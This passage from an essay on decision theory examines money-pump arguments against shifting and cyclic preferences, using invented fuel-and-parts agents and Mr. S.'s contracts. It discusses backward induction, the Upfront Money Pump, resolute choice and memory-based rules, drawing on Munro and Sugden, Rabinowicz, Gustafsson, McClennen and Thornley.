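Munro and Sugden study a general version of this problem, in which a person's ranking of bundles shifts with what he owns. They assume a no-cycle condition, under which willing exchanges never leave him wanting back what he gave up. Given that assumption, they are right that money-pump arguments have no force against their theory, but the strength of this defense depends largely on why anyone should accept the assumption.

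Munro and Sugden argue partly by analogy with ordinary consumer theory. Economists usually assume that a consumer's choices never form a cycle, a condition known as the strong axiom of revealed preference. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it, defended it in 1950 by arguing that a consumer who broke it would be open to a money pump. Munro and Sugden's condition extends this requirement to people whose rankings shift as they trade. The risk of a money pump may be a good reason to want one's preferences to satisfy the condition, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences do.

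They also suggest, without testing it, that people who take part in markets would learn not to have preferences that others could exploit. This would apply to the fuel-and-parts agent if it could revise its rule after losing money, but in the example it can't.

Their psychological argument is stronger. Whatever makes people's preferences depend on what they own also seems to make them reluctant to part with it. A person would have to overcome this reluctance at every step of a cycle, so it tends to prevent a money pump from starting. The argument doesn't cover an agent that pursues whichever goal is below target, because such an agent is drawn to what it lacks.

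One of Munro and Sugden's formulas makes the contrast exact. A person who owns the bundle r gives another bundle x the value

u(x, r) = A(r) · [Σ γᵢ · rᵢ^(ρ−β) · xᵢ^β]^(1/β)

Here γᵢ is a fixed weight for good i, rᵢ is how much of it he owns, and xᵢ is how much of it the other bundle contains. The factor A(r) does not affect how he ranks bundles from a given starting point. The exponent ρ − β determines how owning a good affects the weight he puts on it. Munro and Sugden require ρ to be at least β.

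The sign of ρ − β determines whether someone keeps what he has or pays to switch back and forth. Take X and Y again, with equal fixed weights for fuel and parts. If ρ − β is 1, someone who owns X, with 9 units of fuel and 11 of parts, multiplies the weights by 9 and 11. Parts count for more because he has more of them, so he keeps X. Someone who owns Y keeps Y for the same reason. If ρ − β were −1, which Munro and Sugden don't allow, the owner of X would multiply the weights by 1/9 and 1/11. Fuel would then count for more because he has less of it, so he would prefer Y. Once he owned Y, he would prefer X.

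Munro and Sugden derive a second function, [Σ γᵢ · xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), which does not depend on what the person currently owns. When ρ is at least as large as β, this function never falls when he makes an exchange willingly, and it rises whenever he strictly prefers the new bundle. They call the ranking it represents his long-run preferences. His immediate preferences keep changing as he trades, but his trades move him up the long-run ranking.

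Their general proof doesn't rely on this formula. Suppose a person can exchange goods at fixed prices, and consider the set of all bundles he could still reach from his current holdings through exchanges he is willing to make. Whenever he makes an exchange that he strictly prefers, the set shrinks, because the no-cycle condition prevents him from returning to some of those bundles. Munro and Sugden use the size of the set to show that his holdings approach bundles from which he would not want to move. When the fuel-and-parts agent follows the strict switching rule and is offered only two-for-two swaps, the set does not shrink, because it contains the same two holdings, X and Y, before and after each trade.

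Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, come closer to the agent with two targets, since they list aspiration levels among possible reference points. In one of their examples, which has only two options, a person who has x chooses y, and a person who has y chooses x. They call this erratic and say it fails even minimal requirements of rationality.

They also show why people who are biased toward the status quo can't behave in this way. In the model they use, if a person ever picks an option from a given set, then once he has that option, he will pick only it from that set. He may move once, but then he stays. The agent in the fee pump picks Y when it has X, then picks something else as soon as it has Y.

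### Losses that don't go in a circle

Apesteguia and Ballester apply the same theory to addiction, which shows how easy the rising-quantity test is to pass. They describe an addict as someone who either maintains his present level of consumption or increases it. Because his consumption never falls, he can't return to a level he has left, so he passes the test.

Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with three levels of consumption: none, some and a lot. Someone who consumes nothing prefers some to none, but prefers none to a lot. Once he is used to some, he prefers a lot. If all three levels are available, he moves from none to some, then to a lot, and stays there. If only none and a lot are available, he stays at none. They suggest this may be why campaigns that present drug use as all or nothing sometimes prevent addiction.

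The addict ends up with something he would have refused if the dealer had offered it at the start. There is no cycle, so nobody collects a fee for returning him to where he began. But a seller who knows how the addict's preferences will change has good reason to offer him the smaller amount first.

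## Foresight as a defence, and a trade sequence that defeats it

The fuel-and-parts agent loses to the fee pump because it judges each trade as if no other would follow. An agent that looked ahead would see that the trades lead back to X, and could stop. By the end of the 1990s, many philosophers thought that this kind of foresight protected even people with cyclic preferences from the money pump. Rabinowicz calls this the modern view in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), and quotes Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that a person in this position "need not act as if he wore blinders".

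### Working back from the last offer

Backward induction turns looking ahead into a procedure. Suppose the agent holds X, which is 9 units of fuel and 11 of parts, and knows that the trader will make exactly 100 offers. Each is an offer to swap whatever the agent then holds, X or Y, for the other, at a fee of 1. Refusing doesn't end the series, because the next offer comes anyway. The agent compares the positions in which its choices will finally leave it, judges them by the goal active when it chooses, and will pay at most 1 more for the position with more of that good. (This example and the others below about fuel and parts are invented.)

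- At offer 100, nothing follows. An agent holding X wants fuel and pays for Y, and an agent holding Y wants parts and pays for X. So it swaps whatever it has.
- At offer 99, an agent holding X knows this. If it accepts, it will swap back at offer 100 and finish with 9 units of fuel, having paid twice. If it refuses, it will swap at offer 100 and finish with 11 units, having paid once. Fuel is active, so it refuses. An agent holding Y reasons the same way about parts.
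- At offer 98, the agent knows it will refuse the next offer and accept the last. Accepting now would again mean that the last swap takes it back to where it is, so it refuses, and it refuses every earlier offer for the same reason.

The agent turns down 99 offers, accepts one, and finishes with Y and 1 less in money. A myopic agent would have paid 100 and finished with X. The foresighted agent paid once, for fuel when it wanted fuel, and was not led through a cycle of trades.

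The agent sometimes does even better if the trader goes away after a refusal. With two offers to come, it keeps X and pays nothing, because accepting the first would lead it to pay again to return. With three, it can safely accept the first, because it knows it will refuse the next offer once it holds Y and two offers remain. It never pays more than one fee, however long the series.

This protection is fairly general. If refusing every offer would leave the agent with X, no series of swaps between X and Y can make it finish with X and less money. After each refusal it still holds X, fuel is still active, and it ranks final positions the same way. At the last offer, it can get at least X by refusing. Knowing that, it can also get a result at least as good as X by refusing the offer before, and so on back to the first.

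Foresight also protects Mr. S. from the standard money pump. He prefers contract A, the full professorship, to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose he holds A, and the department head will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A at a charge of $25, stopping as soon as he refuses. He would accept the last offer, since he prefers A less $25 to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A less $25, which he likes less than C, so he would refuse it. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, so he takes C, refuses the next swap, and pays nothing.

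Rabinowicz had defended this conclusion in 1995. He shows in the later essay that it holds for any number of contracts and any number of rounds, provided that refusing ends the series. A person who predicts his own choices correctly will never finish with something he likes less than what he began with, because he could have refused the first offer. He will also stop before completing a single round. If he expected to complete one, there would be an earlier point at which he held the same contract he would finish with and had paid less for it, so he would stop there.

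### An offer that keeps coming back

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works against people who reason this way. He kept the three offers and three stages but made the trader persistent, so that a refused offer comes back at the next stage. The table works backward through every situation Mr. S. might face, again with a $25 charge on the last swap only.

| Stage | He holds | If he accepts, he finishes with | If he refuses, he finishes with |
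|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A less $25 | B |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | A |
| 2 | C | A less $25 | B |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | A less $25 | B |

In every row he prefers the result of accepting, so he makes all three trades. He pays $25 to end up with the contract he started with, even though he foresaw all three trades. Refusing the first offer would only have delayed the trades, and he would have finished with B.

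Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with longer cycles and more rounds, as long as the accumulated charges never reverse the person's preferences. If the person is going to accept every later offer, accepting this one adds one more trade, which moves his final contract one step along the cycle to one he prefers.

A trader's persistence doesn't hurt the fuel-and-parts agent, however. The trader with 100 offers was just as persistent and collected one fee. With only two holdings, an extra trade leaves the agent with the holding it is now trying to get away from, rather than something better.

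The reasoning in the table also faces a well-known objection. To decide what to do at the first stage, Mr. S. has to predict what he would do after refusing, yet by the table's reasoning refusing would be irrational. Why should a man who has just behaved irrationally expect to behave rationally from then on? Rabinowicz, in *Grappling With the Centipede*, sets out two demands that backward induction seems to make here, both of which look unreasonable. Everyone must expect rational choices at every point that play could in principle reach, and must keep that confidence even at points that only irrational play could reach.

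*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how Mr. S. could escape by dropping them. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would then choose foolishly, turn down every other offer, and be left with C. If he refuses it, he expects to choose sensibly and get B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses and avoids the pump. His expectations are consistent because, on this view, accepting is the irrational move, and he expects to choose foolishly only after making it.

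### Paying first

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz got around the objection in 2020 with a pump that is also shorter. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, they reverse the order of the offers and make acceptance, instead of refusal, the move that ends things. They call it the Upfront Money Pump. With Mr. S. holding A, it goes like this:

1. The department head offers to let him keep A for $25, with no further offers.
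2. If he declines, the department head offers him B for A, free of charge.
3. If he declines that too, the department head offers him C for A, again free. Whatever he answers, the dealings are over.

At the third offer, Mr. S. would take C, which he prefers to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first is then a choice between A less $25 and B. He prefers A, the full professorship, even with the charge, so he pays $25 to keep a contract he already had.

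Mr. S. loses the $25 in this pump because of his foresight. A myopic Mr. S. would have been unharmed. He would have seen no point in paying for A while he had it, turned down B because he prefers A, and taken C without paying.

He can lose a good deal more. Suppose that one extra cent never reverses his preference between neighbouring contracts in the cycle, however much he would already be paying. The department head can then announce a list of 100,000,002 offers. The last is C for 1 cent, the one before it is B for 2 cents, the one before that is A for 3 cents, and so on back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. Mr. S. prefers each offer to the next, so he accepts the first and pays more than a million dollars to keep what he has.

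The argument requires less trust in one's own future rationality because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating, a notion Rabinowicz had used earlier in his defence of backward induction. In these problems, it is enough to assume that Mr. S. stays rational, and trusts himself to, at points he can reach by rational moves. They show this by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Mr. S. would then reach the second offer having made only rational moves. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, he would reach the third, still having made only rational moves, and would take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer was not rational, and he would have taken B. Since he prefers A less $25 to B, refusing the first offer was not rational either.

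The proof doesn't depend on what Mr. S. would do after an irrational choice. A similar proof for the persistent trader fails because it would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A less $25. He would face two more choices after accepting, and if accepting were irrational, nothing guarantees that he would make those choices rationally.

Aumann (1998) had already proved a related result in game theory, in *On the Centipede Game*. Two players take turns deciding whether to end the game, and backward induction implies that the first player should end it at once. Aumann shows that the first player will do so if it is common knowledge from the start that the players will choose rationally at the points play actually reaches, whatever they would do at other points.

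All this applies to people with cyclic preferences, which an agent with ranked goals can easily acquire. Rabinowicz's essay gives the example of a lawn that people cross to save time. One extra crossing never does visible damage, but many do. Someone who ranks the lawn's looks first and saving time second will therefore prefer each extra crossing to stopping, but will also prefer an untouched lawn to a worn one.

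Fuel and parts can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent puts fuel first, but its gauge can't detect a difference of one unit, and when fuel looks the same it goes by parts. It prefers (8, 6) to (9, 5), and (7, 7) to (8, 6), because it notices only the extra parts. But it prefers (9, 5) to (7, 7), because it can detect a difference of two units of fuel. If it holds (9, 5), a trader can charge it 1 to keep that holding by announcing that the next offers will be (7, 7) and then (8, 6). Dictionary order keeps an agent safe when it measures exactly, but fails here, even though fuel is short throughout and the agent never switches goals.

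### The same method with two holdings

The agent that switches goals and measures exactly will never pay to keep X if refusing every offer leaves it with X. To make the agent pay because of its foresight, a trader has to make sure that the agent's holding, and so its active goal, changes before the last offer.

Suppose the agent holds X and the trader offers it two ways to get Y. It can pay 1 for Y, after which the trader will make no more offers, or it can take Y for free, in which case the trader will later offer to swap Y back for X, also for free. The agent reasons backward. Once it held Y, parts would be the active goal, so it would accept the swap back to X. Taking Y for free would therefore leave it with 9 units of fuel, while paying would leave it with 11. Because fuel is the active goal now, the agent pays.

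The agent could have had Y for nothing by taking the free swap and declining the later offer. It knows this, but it also knows that it wouldn't decline. A myopic agent would have swapped to Y and back to X for free.

Both recommended choices end the dealings, so the weaker assumption about rationality is enough. If declining to pay were rational, the agent would reach the later offer without having made a mistake, follow the goal active at that point, and end up back at X. That is worse than paying 1 for Y, judged by the goal active at the start.

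Still, this trade sequence proves less than the Upfront Money Pump. Mr. S. paid for the contract he already had, while the agent paid for a holding it wanted and didn't already have. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz raise this difficulty about a pump by the philosopher John Cantwell, in which someone with cyclic preferences first chooses one of three branches. One branch offers B for free or A for a small charge, another offers C for free or B for a charge, and the third offers A for free or C for a charge. Whichever branch he takes, he pays for something he could have had for free on another. But he may be better off than when he started, and it isn't clear that anyone has profited at his expense.

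A small change removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent holds X today but has already arranged for its supplier to exchange it for Y tomorrow morning at no further cost. A trader says that tomorrow he will offer it X in exchange for Y, free of charge, unless it pays him 1 now to stay away. Today the agent wants fuel. It predicts that tomorrow it would accept his offer and be back to 9 units, so it pays. If it had ignored the trader on both days, it would have had Y without paying anything.

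*Money-Pump Arguments* counts it as irrational to pay for a position that one could have had by turning down all the exploiter's offers. By that standard this is exploitation, since the agent has paid the trader to stay away and received neither fuel nor parts from him. It is open to dispute, however, whether an agent that pays to bind its later self has really lost anything.

The payment can grow, as it did for Mr. S. Suppose there are three stages before the final free choice. At X, the agent can pay 3 for Y and stop, or take Y for free and continue. At Y, it can then pay 2 for X and stop, or take X for free and continue. At X again, it can pay 1 for Y and stop, or take Y for free and continue to a last offer of X. It would accept that last offer and return to X, so at the stage before it would pay 1 for Y. Knowing that, it would earlier have paid 2 for X, since by the goal active at Y,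 X at a price of 2 is worth 1 more than Y at a price of 1. For the same reason, it pays 3 at the start. With 99 stages, it would pay 99. An agent that capped each single payment, instead of limiting how much more it will pay for the better position, would avoid this and lose at most 1 at a time.

The agent with two targets also has a defence that Mr. S. lacks. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares people caught in money pumps to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, yet neither has chosen irrationally. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. Mr. S. wants the same things at every stage, so his earlier and later selves should be able to coordinate. This reply is weaker against the fuel-and-parts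 agent, which wants fuel at X and parts at Y.

Such an agent seems more like a married couple that Rabinowicz describes. They own x jointly, and either may trade it. The wife likes y best, x next and z least, but her husband prefers z to y. A trader lets the wife exchange x for y, then the husband y for z, then the wife z for x, and collects a fee each time. Neither of them has cyclic preferences, and both know what is going on. Rabinowicz thinks each has acted rationally, though together they have paid three fees and still own only x.

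Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss a pump by Tom Dougherty that doesn't rely on backward induction. A person with cyclic preferences starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and trades a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A at a small charge. He wants each trade whether or not he makes the others, so he doesn't need to predict anything. But this assumes that his preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many he has. The fuel-and-parts agent's preference does, so the pump can't be applied to it unchanged.

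### What the agent has to know

The agent that paid only one fee knew in advance that there would be 100 offers. If the trader had announced them ten at a time, and the agent had taken each batch to be the last, it would have refused the first nine offers in every batch and accepted the tenth. It would have paid ten fees and ended up back at X. If he had announced them one at a time, it would have accepted every offer and paid 100 fees, as the myopic agent did. The trader can collect each fee after the first only if this agent doesn't expect the next batch, whereas he had no reason to hide his plans from the myopic agent.

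An agent that is unsure how many offers are coming can't use backward induction in its simple form. Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, point out that the method is defined only for games with perfect information. Economists also appeal to its logic in other settings, but Catonini and Penta say its meaning there is unclear, and they propose a new solution concept to fill the gap.

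*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, contains an example close to the fee pump. A man willingly sells his piano for €500. Once it is gone, he values a piano of the same quality at more than €700, so he buys one for €700. He has a piano again but is €200 poorer. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" because they shift away from whatever the person has.

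If the man knew about both offers when he received the first, he could work out that selling his piano would lead him to buy one back at a loss, so he would keep it. He loses €200 only if the chance to buy comes as a surprise, and he can lose it again each time he is surprised. Von Weizsäcker expects that if many people were like this, arbitrageurs would arise to live off them. But he doubts that this would last, partly because someone who keeps going through the same circle will eventually understand what is happening.

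A loss to unforeseen offers is weak evidence of irrationality. The philosopher Rachael Briggs, whom Gustafsson cites, suggests that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, not whether he knows more than the agent. By that test, the agent is merely unlucky if a trader who seemed to be leaving for good returns. This excuse is weaker if the trader comes every Monday. An agent that still expects his tenth visit to be the last forms expectations badly, whether or not its way of choosing between fuel and parts is also at fault.

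The fuel-and-parts agent also has to know which goal will be active later, so it must expect its ranking to reverse. People with cyclic preferences have an easier task, since Rabinowicz assumes that they know their preferences and expect them to stay the same. Suppose that at X the agent expects to keep wanting fuel. It will plan to pay once for Y and then keep it. If it pays at the first opportunity, it will want parts once it has Y, and will then plan to pay once for X. It will go on in this way until the offers run out, paying 100 fees even if it knows about all 100 offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this naive choice, which means picking the best available plan without asking whether one will stick to it.

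Von Weizsäcker assumes that people generally accept improvements, even knowing that their tastes will change as a result, provided they expect never to return to where they started. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) argues that when past consumption shapes preferences, sequences of improvements are certain not to go in circles if and only if preferences are adaptive, roughly meaning that they favour what a person already has. An agent drawn to what it lacks therefore can't assume that it won't return to its starting point, and has to check before each trade where its next goal will take it.

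The check is easy when targets are fixed and gauges are exact, because what the agent holds determines which goal is active. It is harder in an organization whose targets change in response to results. Even if the staff whose boss reset their targets after each trade had known every offer the trader would make, they would still have paid him each time unless they had also foreseen how the boss would reset the targets.

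## Sticking to a plan, and remembering past holdings, as defences

An agent that foresees its own change of goal may pay to stop itself from trading back later. It could keep that money if it decided not to trade back and then stuck to the decision. This is called resolute choice, and philosophers disagree about whether people can do it and whether rationality requires it. An agent can also defend itself with no foresight and less self-control by remembering what it used to own and refusing anything worse than that.

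### Acting as one's own agent

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), the philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice with the example of Ulysses, who wants to sail home past the Sirens but expects to follow them once he hears their song. In his model, a woman ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst. She can take the middling one immediately, or wait and choose between the other two. But if she waits, she will come to prefer the outcome she now ranks worst.

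The fuel-and-parts agent can face the same problem. (All the examples with fuel and parts are again invented.) It holds X, which is (9, 11), and is offered Y, which is (11, 9). It can get Y by paying 1, or get it for free with a later offer to swap back. While it wants fuel, it ranks Y for free first, Y for 1 second, and X last. Once it holds Y, it wants parts and prefers X.

A myopic chooser waits and ends up with the outcome she first ranked worst. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the middling one. In McClennen's example, she pays someone a fee to carry out instructions she can't later cancel, much as Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. This has drawbacks besides the fee, since Ulysses can't act freely while he is tied up and would be in trouble if his crew mutinied.

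McClennen objects that she is paying for a service she could perform herself. Whatever she wants at the time, she would rather get the best outcome for nothing than pay a fee for it. Likewise, the fuel-and-parts agent would rather have Y for nothing than Y for 1, whichever goal is active, because the two differ only in money. The economist Menahem Yaari had compared people with changing preferences to players in a game who can't coordinate and so all do worse than they could have together. On his account, such people have to settle for second best. McClennen thinks they can cooperate with their later selves instead. He describes a resolute person as one who sticks to her plan as long as events turn out as she expected.

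He does not want earlier selves to tyrannize over later ones, so he defends a plan only if no other plan would be better from the point of view of every self involved.

If the trader announces 100 offers to swap X and Y for a fee of 1 each, any plan that includes a round trip fails McClennen's test, because without the round trip the agent would have the same goods and 2 more in money. The only plans that pass are to refuse every offer and keep X, or to accept one offer and keep Y. A resolute agent that starts with X wants fuel, so it pays 1 for Y and refuses the other 99 offers.

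An agent that uses backward induction also pays only one fee here, so being resolute would save it nothing. Being resolute helps when a trader charges the agent for protection from its own later choices. If the trader offers Y for 1, or Y for free with a later chance to swap back, a resolute agent takes Y for free and keeps it. In the longer version, where a sophisticated agent would pay 99 for Y, a resolute agent takes every free swap, refuses the last offer, and pays nothing.

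McClennen's test doesn't settle which of the agent's goals should prevail. An agent that starts with X plans to keep Y, and one that starts with Y plans to keep X. Calling this cooperation makes sense when the choice is between Y for free and Y for 1, because both selves gain. It makes less sense when the agent refuses 99 chances to bring parts up to target, because the self that wants parts gains nothing from the agreement.

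Resolute choice also protects Mr. S. from the Upfront Money Pump, in which he pays $25 to keep contract A because he foresees that he would otherwise finish with B. If he is resolute, he plans to refuse all three offers, and he turns down C when the department head finally offers it, even though he prefers C to A.

He first has to pick a plan, which is hard because he always prefers some other contract to the one he is considering. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a rule that would help. It excludes an option X only if he prefers some option Y both to X and to every option he likes less than X. The rule excludes A less $25, because he prefers A both to it and to B, the only option he likes less. He can still aim for A, B or C, and none of those plans involves paying.

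### Choosing as if from scratch

Resolute choice conflicts with a principle that McClennen calls separability. Under this principle, a person at any later point in a series of choices should choose as she would if she faced the remaining choices without having made the earlier ones. An agent that had Y without having planned to keep it would swap it for X, so by this principle an agent that planned to keep Y should swap it too.

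McClennen considers several arguments for separability, including the argument that only the preferences a person has now can cause her to act now. He answers that this settles little, because she may now prefer to do what she earlier intended. Other defenders appeal to intuition, but he replies that after 40 years of debate, many people plainly have the opposite intuition.

A more promising argument for separability would be that people who reject it lose out. Decision theorists argue against myopia in the same way, since people who look ahead do better than those who don't. But McClennen thinks this kind of argument also supports being resolute, because resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones. Resolute choosers save money and keep the freedom and flexibility that Ulysses gives up.

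This comparison matters only if people can be resolute. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter from McClennen's earlier book, sets out the objection that they can't. On this view, people make resolutions but always choose as they would have without them, so those who try to be resolute behave just like myopic choosers. If that is true, sophisticated choosers can't be criticised for failing to save money with a plan they were unable to carry out.

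This objection is decisive for an agent that follows the strict switching rule. The rule does not depend on past decisions, so once the agent has Y, it will trade back regardless of what it decided at X. A resolute agent needs a different rule.

### Six accounts of how people stick to plans

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. He has in mind people like Mr. S., whose preferences stay the same throughout and cover everything they care about. Some of his objections are weaker against an agent that follows a rule and has no settled overall preference.

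The simplest account is that people carry out their plans even when they now prefer not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. If Mr. S. prefers C to A after taking everything into account, he should take C. Adopting the plan may have been useful, but that no longer matters by the third offer, when keeping the plan only stops him from getting the contract he prefers.

This objection is weaker against the fuel-and-parts agent. When it holds Y and wants parts, its switching rule ignores fuel, so it isn't taking everything into account. If it refuses to swap back, it acts against its active goal, but it has no overall preference to act against. The plan also serves one of its goals, since it keeps fuel above target. Someone who thinks the agent's preference is simply whatever its active goal favours will not accept this reply.

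Perhaps Mr. S. changes his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he no longer wants B or C. Gustafsson welcomes this, because if Mr. S. has to change his preferences to avoid losing money, there seems to have been something wrong with them. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that changing one's preferences is an option that wasn't in the original problem. If we include it, we can also attach a cost to it, and if the cost is high enough, Mr. S. will do better to pay the $25.

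The first of these points applies to the fuel-and-parts agent with little change. If the agent has to give up the strict switching rule to avoid the fee pump, that counts against the rule but not against goal switching in general, since the agent could adopt one of the switching rules that resist the pump.

Others suggest that a person who adopts a plan can't then break it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people can usually break their plans. Odysseus can't, but only because he has himself tied to the mast. Being tied up is again an extra option, and it could have drawbacks.

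An organization can remove options more easily than a person can. Suppose a company's board forbids its buyers to give up any fuel this month. A buyer who wants parts then can't trade the fuel away. If the board issues the order only after the trader arrives, the order is an extra move of the kind Gustafsson describes, and it might be expensive. If the order was already in force, the buyers never faced the pump in its original form.

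On the fourth account, Mr. S. keeps his preferences among the contracts but also has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which leads him to stick to the plan. Gustafsson replies that anything Mr. S. cares about should already be part of his overall preferences, so a second level is unnecessary. This reply assumes that he has overall preferences to which steadfastness can be added. The fuel-and-parts agent has only its two goals and a rule for switching between them. It could treat steadfastness as a third goal, but it would then need a rule for when steadfastness takes priority over fuel or parts.

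The fifth account counts sticking to the plan as part of the outcome, so Mr. S. chooses between keeping A as planned and taking C in breach of his plan. Whether outcomes may be described this finely is a separate question. Gustafsson objects that by the third offer, Mr. S. has no good reason to care about the plan. Apart from the plan, he prefers C to A, and he already did when he made the plan. Gustafsson also finds it seemingly irrational to refuse a trade merely to avoid being pumped, because once Mr. S. can no longer keep A for free, that lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

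The objection that appeals to what Mr. S. wanted earlier weakens most when goals switch, because it works only if his preferences don't change. When the fuel-and-parts agent planned to keep Y, it preferred Y to X. Now that it has Y, it prefers X. When it made the plan, it would not have approved of trading back. It still has the goal behind that plan, 10 units of fuel, and would want that fuel again as soon as it was back at X.

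On the last account, a person follows a plan unless he prefers not to. This doesn't help Mr. S., who prefers C to A at the third offer. It might help the fuel-and-parts agent, which may have no overall preference between X and Y because it has no common measure for fuel and parts. In that case it would follow its plan and keep Y. But if its active goal determines its preference, it prefers to trade Y for X and would abandon the plan.

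Gustafsson objects that if someone doesn't prefer sticking to their plan, abandoning it doesn't seem irrational. That may be true, but sticking to it doesn't seem irrational either. The agent can then rationally avoid the loss, even if it could also have rationally incurred it.

### Useful but not required

Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen's and Gustafsson's. He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute person, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He thinks rationality applies to each action separately and depends on what the person believes and values at the time. Some people have more self-control than others, most have more over short periods than long ones, and people can improve it with practice. Self-control is good to have, but Rabinowicz thinks someone who lacks it can still act rationally at every step.

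McClennen, by contrast, regards weakness of will as a sign of imperfect rationality. He thinks advice to restrict one's own future options is for people who aren't fully rational. But he allows that the case for being resolute is weaker for someone who doubts her ability to choose rationally.

Rabinowicz also considers the objection that adopting a plan is an extra option that changes the original problem. He thinks this would be right if adopting a plan and carrying it out were a single decision. But a resolute person can still depart from his plan at each step, so he faces the same series of choices as everyone else.

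He himself proposes that people should consider only the plans they expect to carry out if they adopt them, and choose the best of those. This gives people who know they are resolute more plans to choose from, while others will choose much as sophisticated choosers do.

On this view, the fuel-and-parts agent may be rational to pay 1 for Y if it correctly predicts that it would trade away a free Y. It would have been better off with more self-control, but it had no more at the time. The same goes for the married couple who paid three fees because they couldn't coordinate.

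### Remembering what one used to have

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible, and suggests immunity to money pumps as a less demanding goal. By the paper's definition, an agent is money-pumped when it pays a fee and returns to a decision position it was in before. To avoid this, an agent can try to remember its earlier positions, but it must also let those memories affect its choices, which separability does not allow.

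Under separability, an agent may remember anything and use its memories as evidence. If a trader has come back on nine Mondays, the agent can expect him on the tenth. But it may not refuse a trade merely because it could once have had something better for free. So critics of money-pump arguments aren't quite right when they complain that separability assumes an agent with no memory.

The past does seem to matter in this way in some cases. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses one from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has a treat that she can't divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. Her daughter wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, which she wouldn't have preferred without the toss. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving the treat to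 the winner of a toss is a different outcome from giving it to the same child without one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* defends a memory rule for people with incomplete preferences, who, for some pairs of options, neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Suppose a musician can't say whether she would rather have a certain violin or a certain cello, and an extra $10 with either wouldn't help her decide. She owns the violin. A trader gives her the cello for it, then offers to reverse the trade if she pays him $10. She has no preference against either trade, but after both she has her violin back and is $10 poorer.

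Thornley's rule is that you should not choose anything you like less than an option you turned down earlier. The musician turned down the violin when she took the cello. She prefers having the violin to having it with $10 less, so she refuses the second trade without having to decide which instrument is better.

The fuel-and-parts agent can use a similar rule. It still switches goals, but it remembers every holding it has had, including money, and refuses any trade that would leave it with a holding dominated by an earlier one. This stops both the fee pump and the drain after one trade. In the fee pump, the agent pays 1 to swap X for Y, then refuses to pay another 1 to swap back, because it would have the same fuel and parts as at the start but 2 less money. In the drain, it goes from (9, 12) to (11, 9), then refuses to go to (8, 11), which has less of both goods than its first holding.

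This agent violates separability, because it won't pay 1 to go back to X if it reached Y from X, but it would pay 1 for X if it had started with Y. Gustafsson could say that in the first case it is worrying about a sunk cost. But this at least saves the agent money, whether it cares about fuel or parts at the time.

The memory rule also works when offers come as a surprise. A sophisticated agent that learned of the trader's 100 offers one at a time would pay 100 fees, but an agent with the memory rule pays once, without having to predict anything.

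The rule is less useful against traders who charge upfront. It stops Mr. S. from paying $25 to keep A, because he would be worse off than he already is. But it doesn't stop the fuel-and-parts agent from paying 1 for Y when it could have Y for free. The rule permits a free return to X, since the agent would be no worse off than it was at the start. An agent that looks ahead will therefore expect to make that trade and will pay to avoid it. The rule permits this payment too, because the agent has never held so much fuel before.

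### The costs of a long memory

The memory rule can prevent an agent from getting something it badly wants. Von Weizsäcker's piano owner sells his piano for €500. Under this rule, he would then refuse to buy a similar one for €700, because he would end up with a piano and €200 less than he started with. He would keep the €500, but he might spend years wishing he had a piano.

The rule also needs adjusting if the agent uses up its goods. Suppose it holds (9, 11), and its machinery then consumes 5 units of each good, leaving (4, 6). It needs fuel, and a trader offers it a unit of fuel for a unit of parts. The rule makes it refuse, because (5, 5) is less of both goods than it had before. Refusing makes no sense, since the agent couldn't have kept (9, 11). It should instead compare each offer with what it would have now if it had never traded, or had stopped trading at some earlier point, and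 by that comparison (5, 5) is acceptable.

Another drawback is that the agent misses trades that are worthwhile only because of what follows. Suppose it has gone from (9, 12) to (11, 9), and a trader announces that he will first give it (9, 11.5) for its current holding, and then (12, 12) for that. The agent refuses the first offer because it once held (9, 12), so it never gets the second, which would have met both targets.

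*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes two standards for agents. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. Opportunism is stricter and requires that the agent never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. An agent that follows the memory rule this rigidly is not opportunistic, because it passes up a sure gain when it refuses the first of the two offers. It might do better if it applied the rule only to the final result of a series of trades, but it would then have to know which trades were coming.

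### Small bribes

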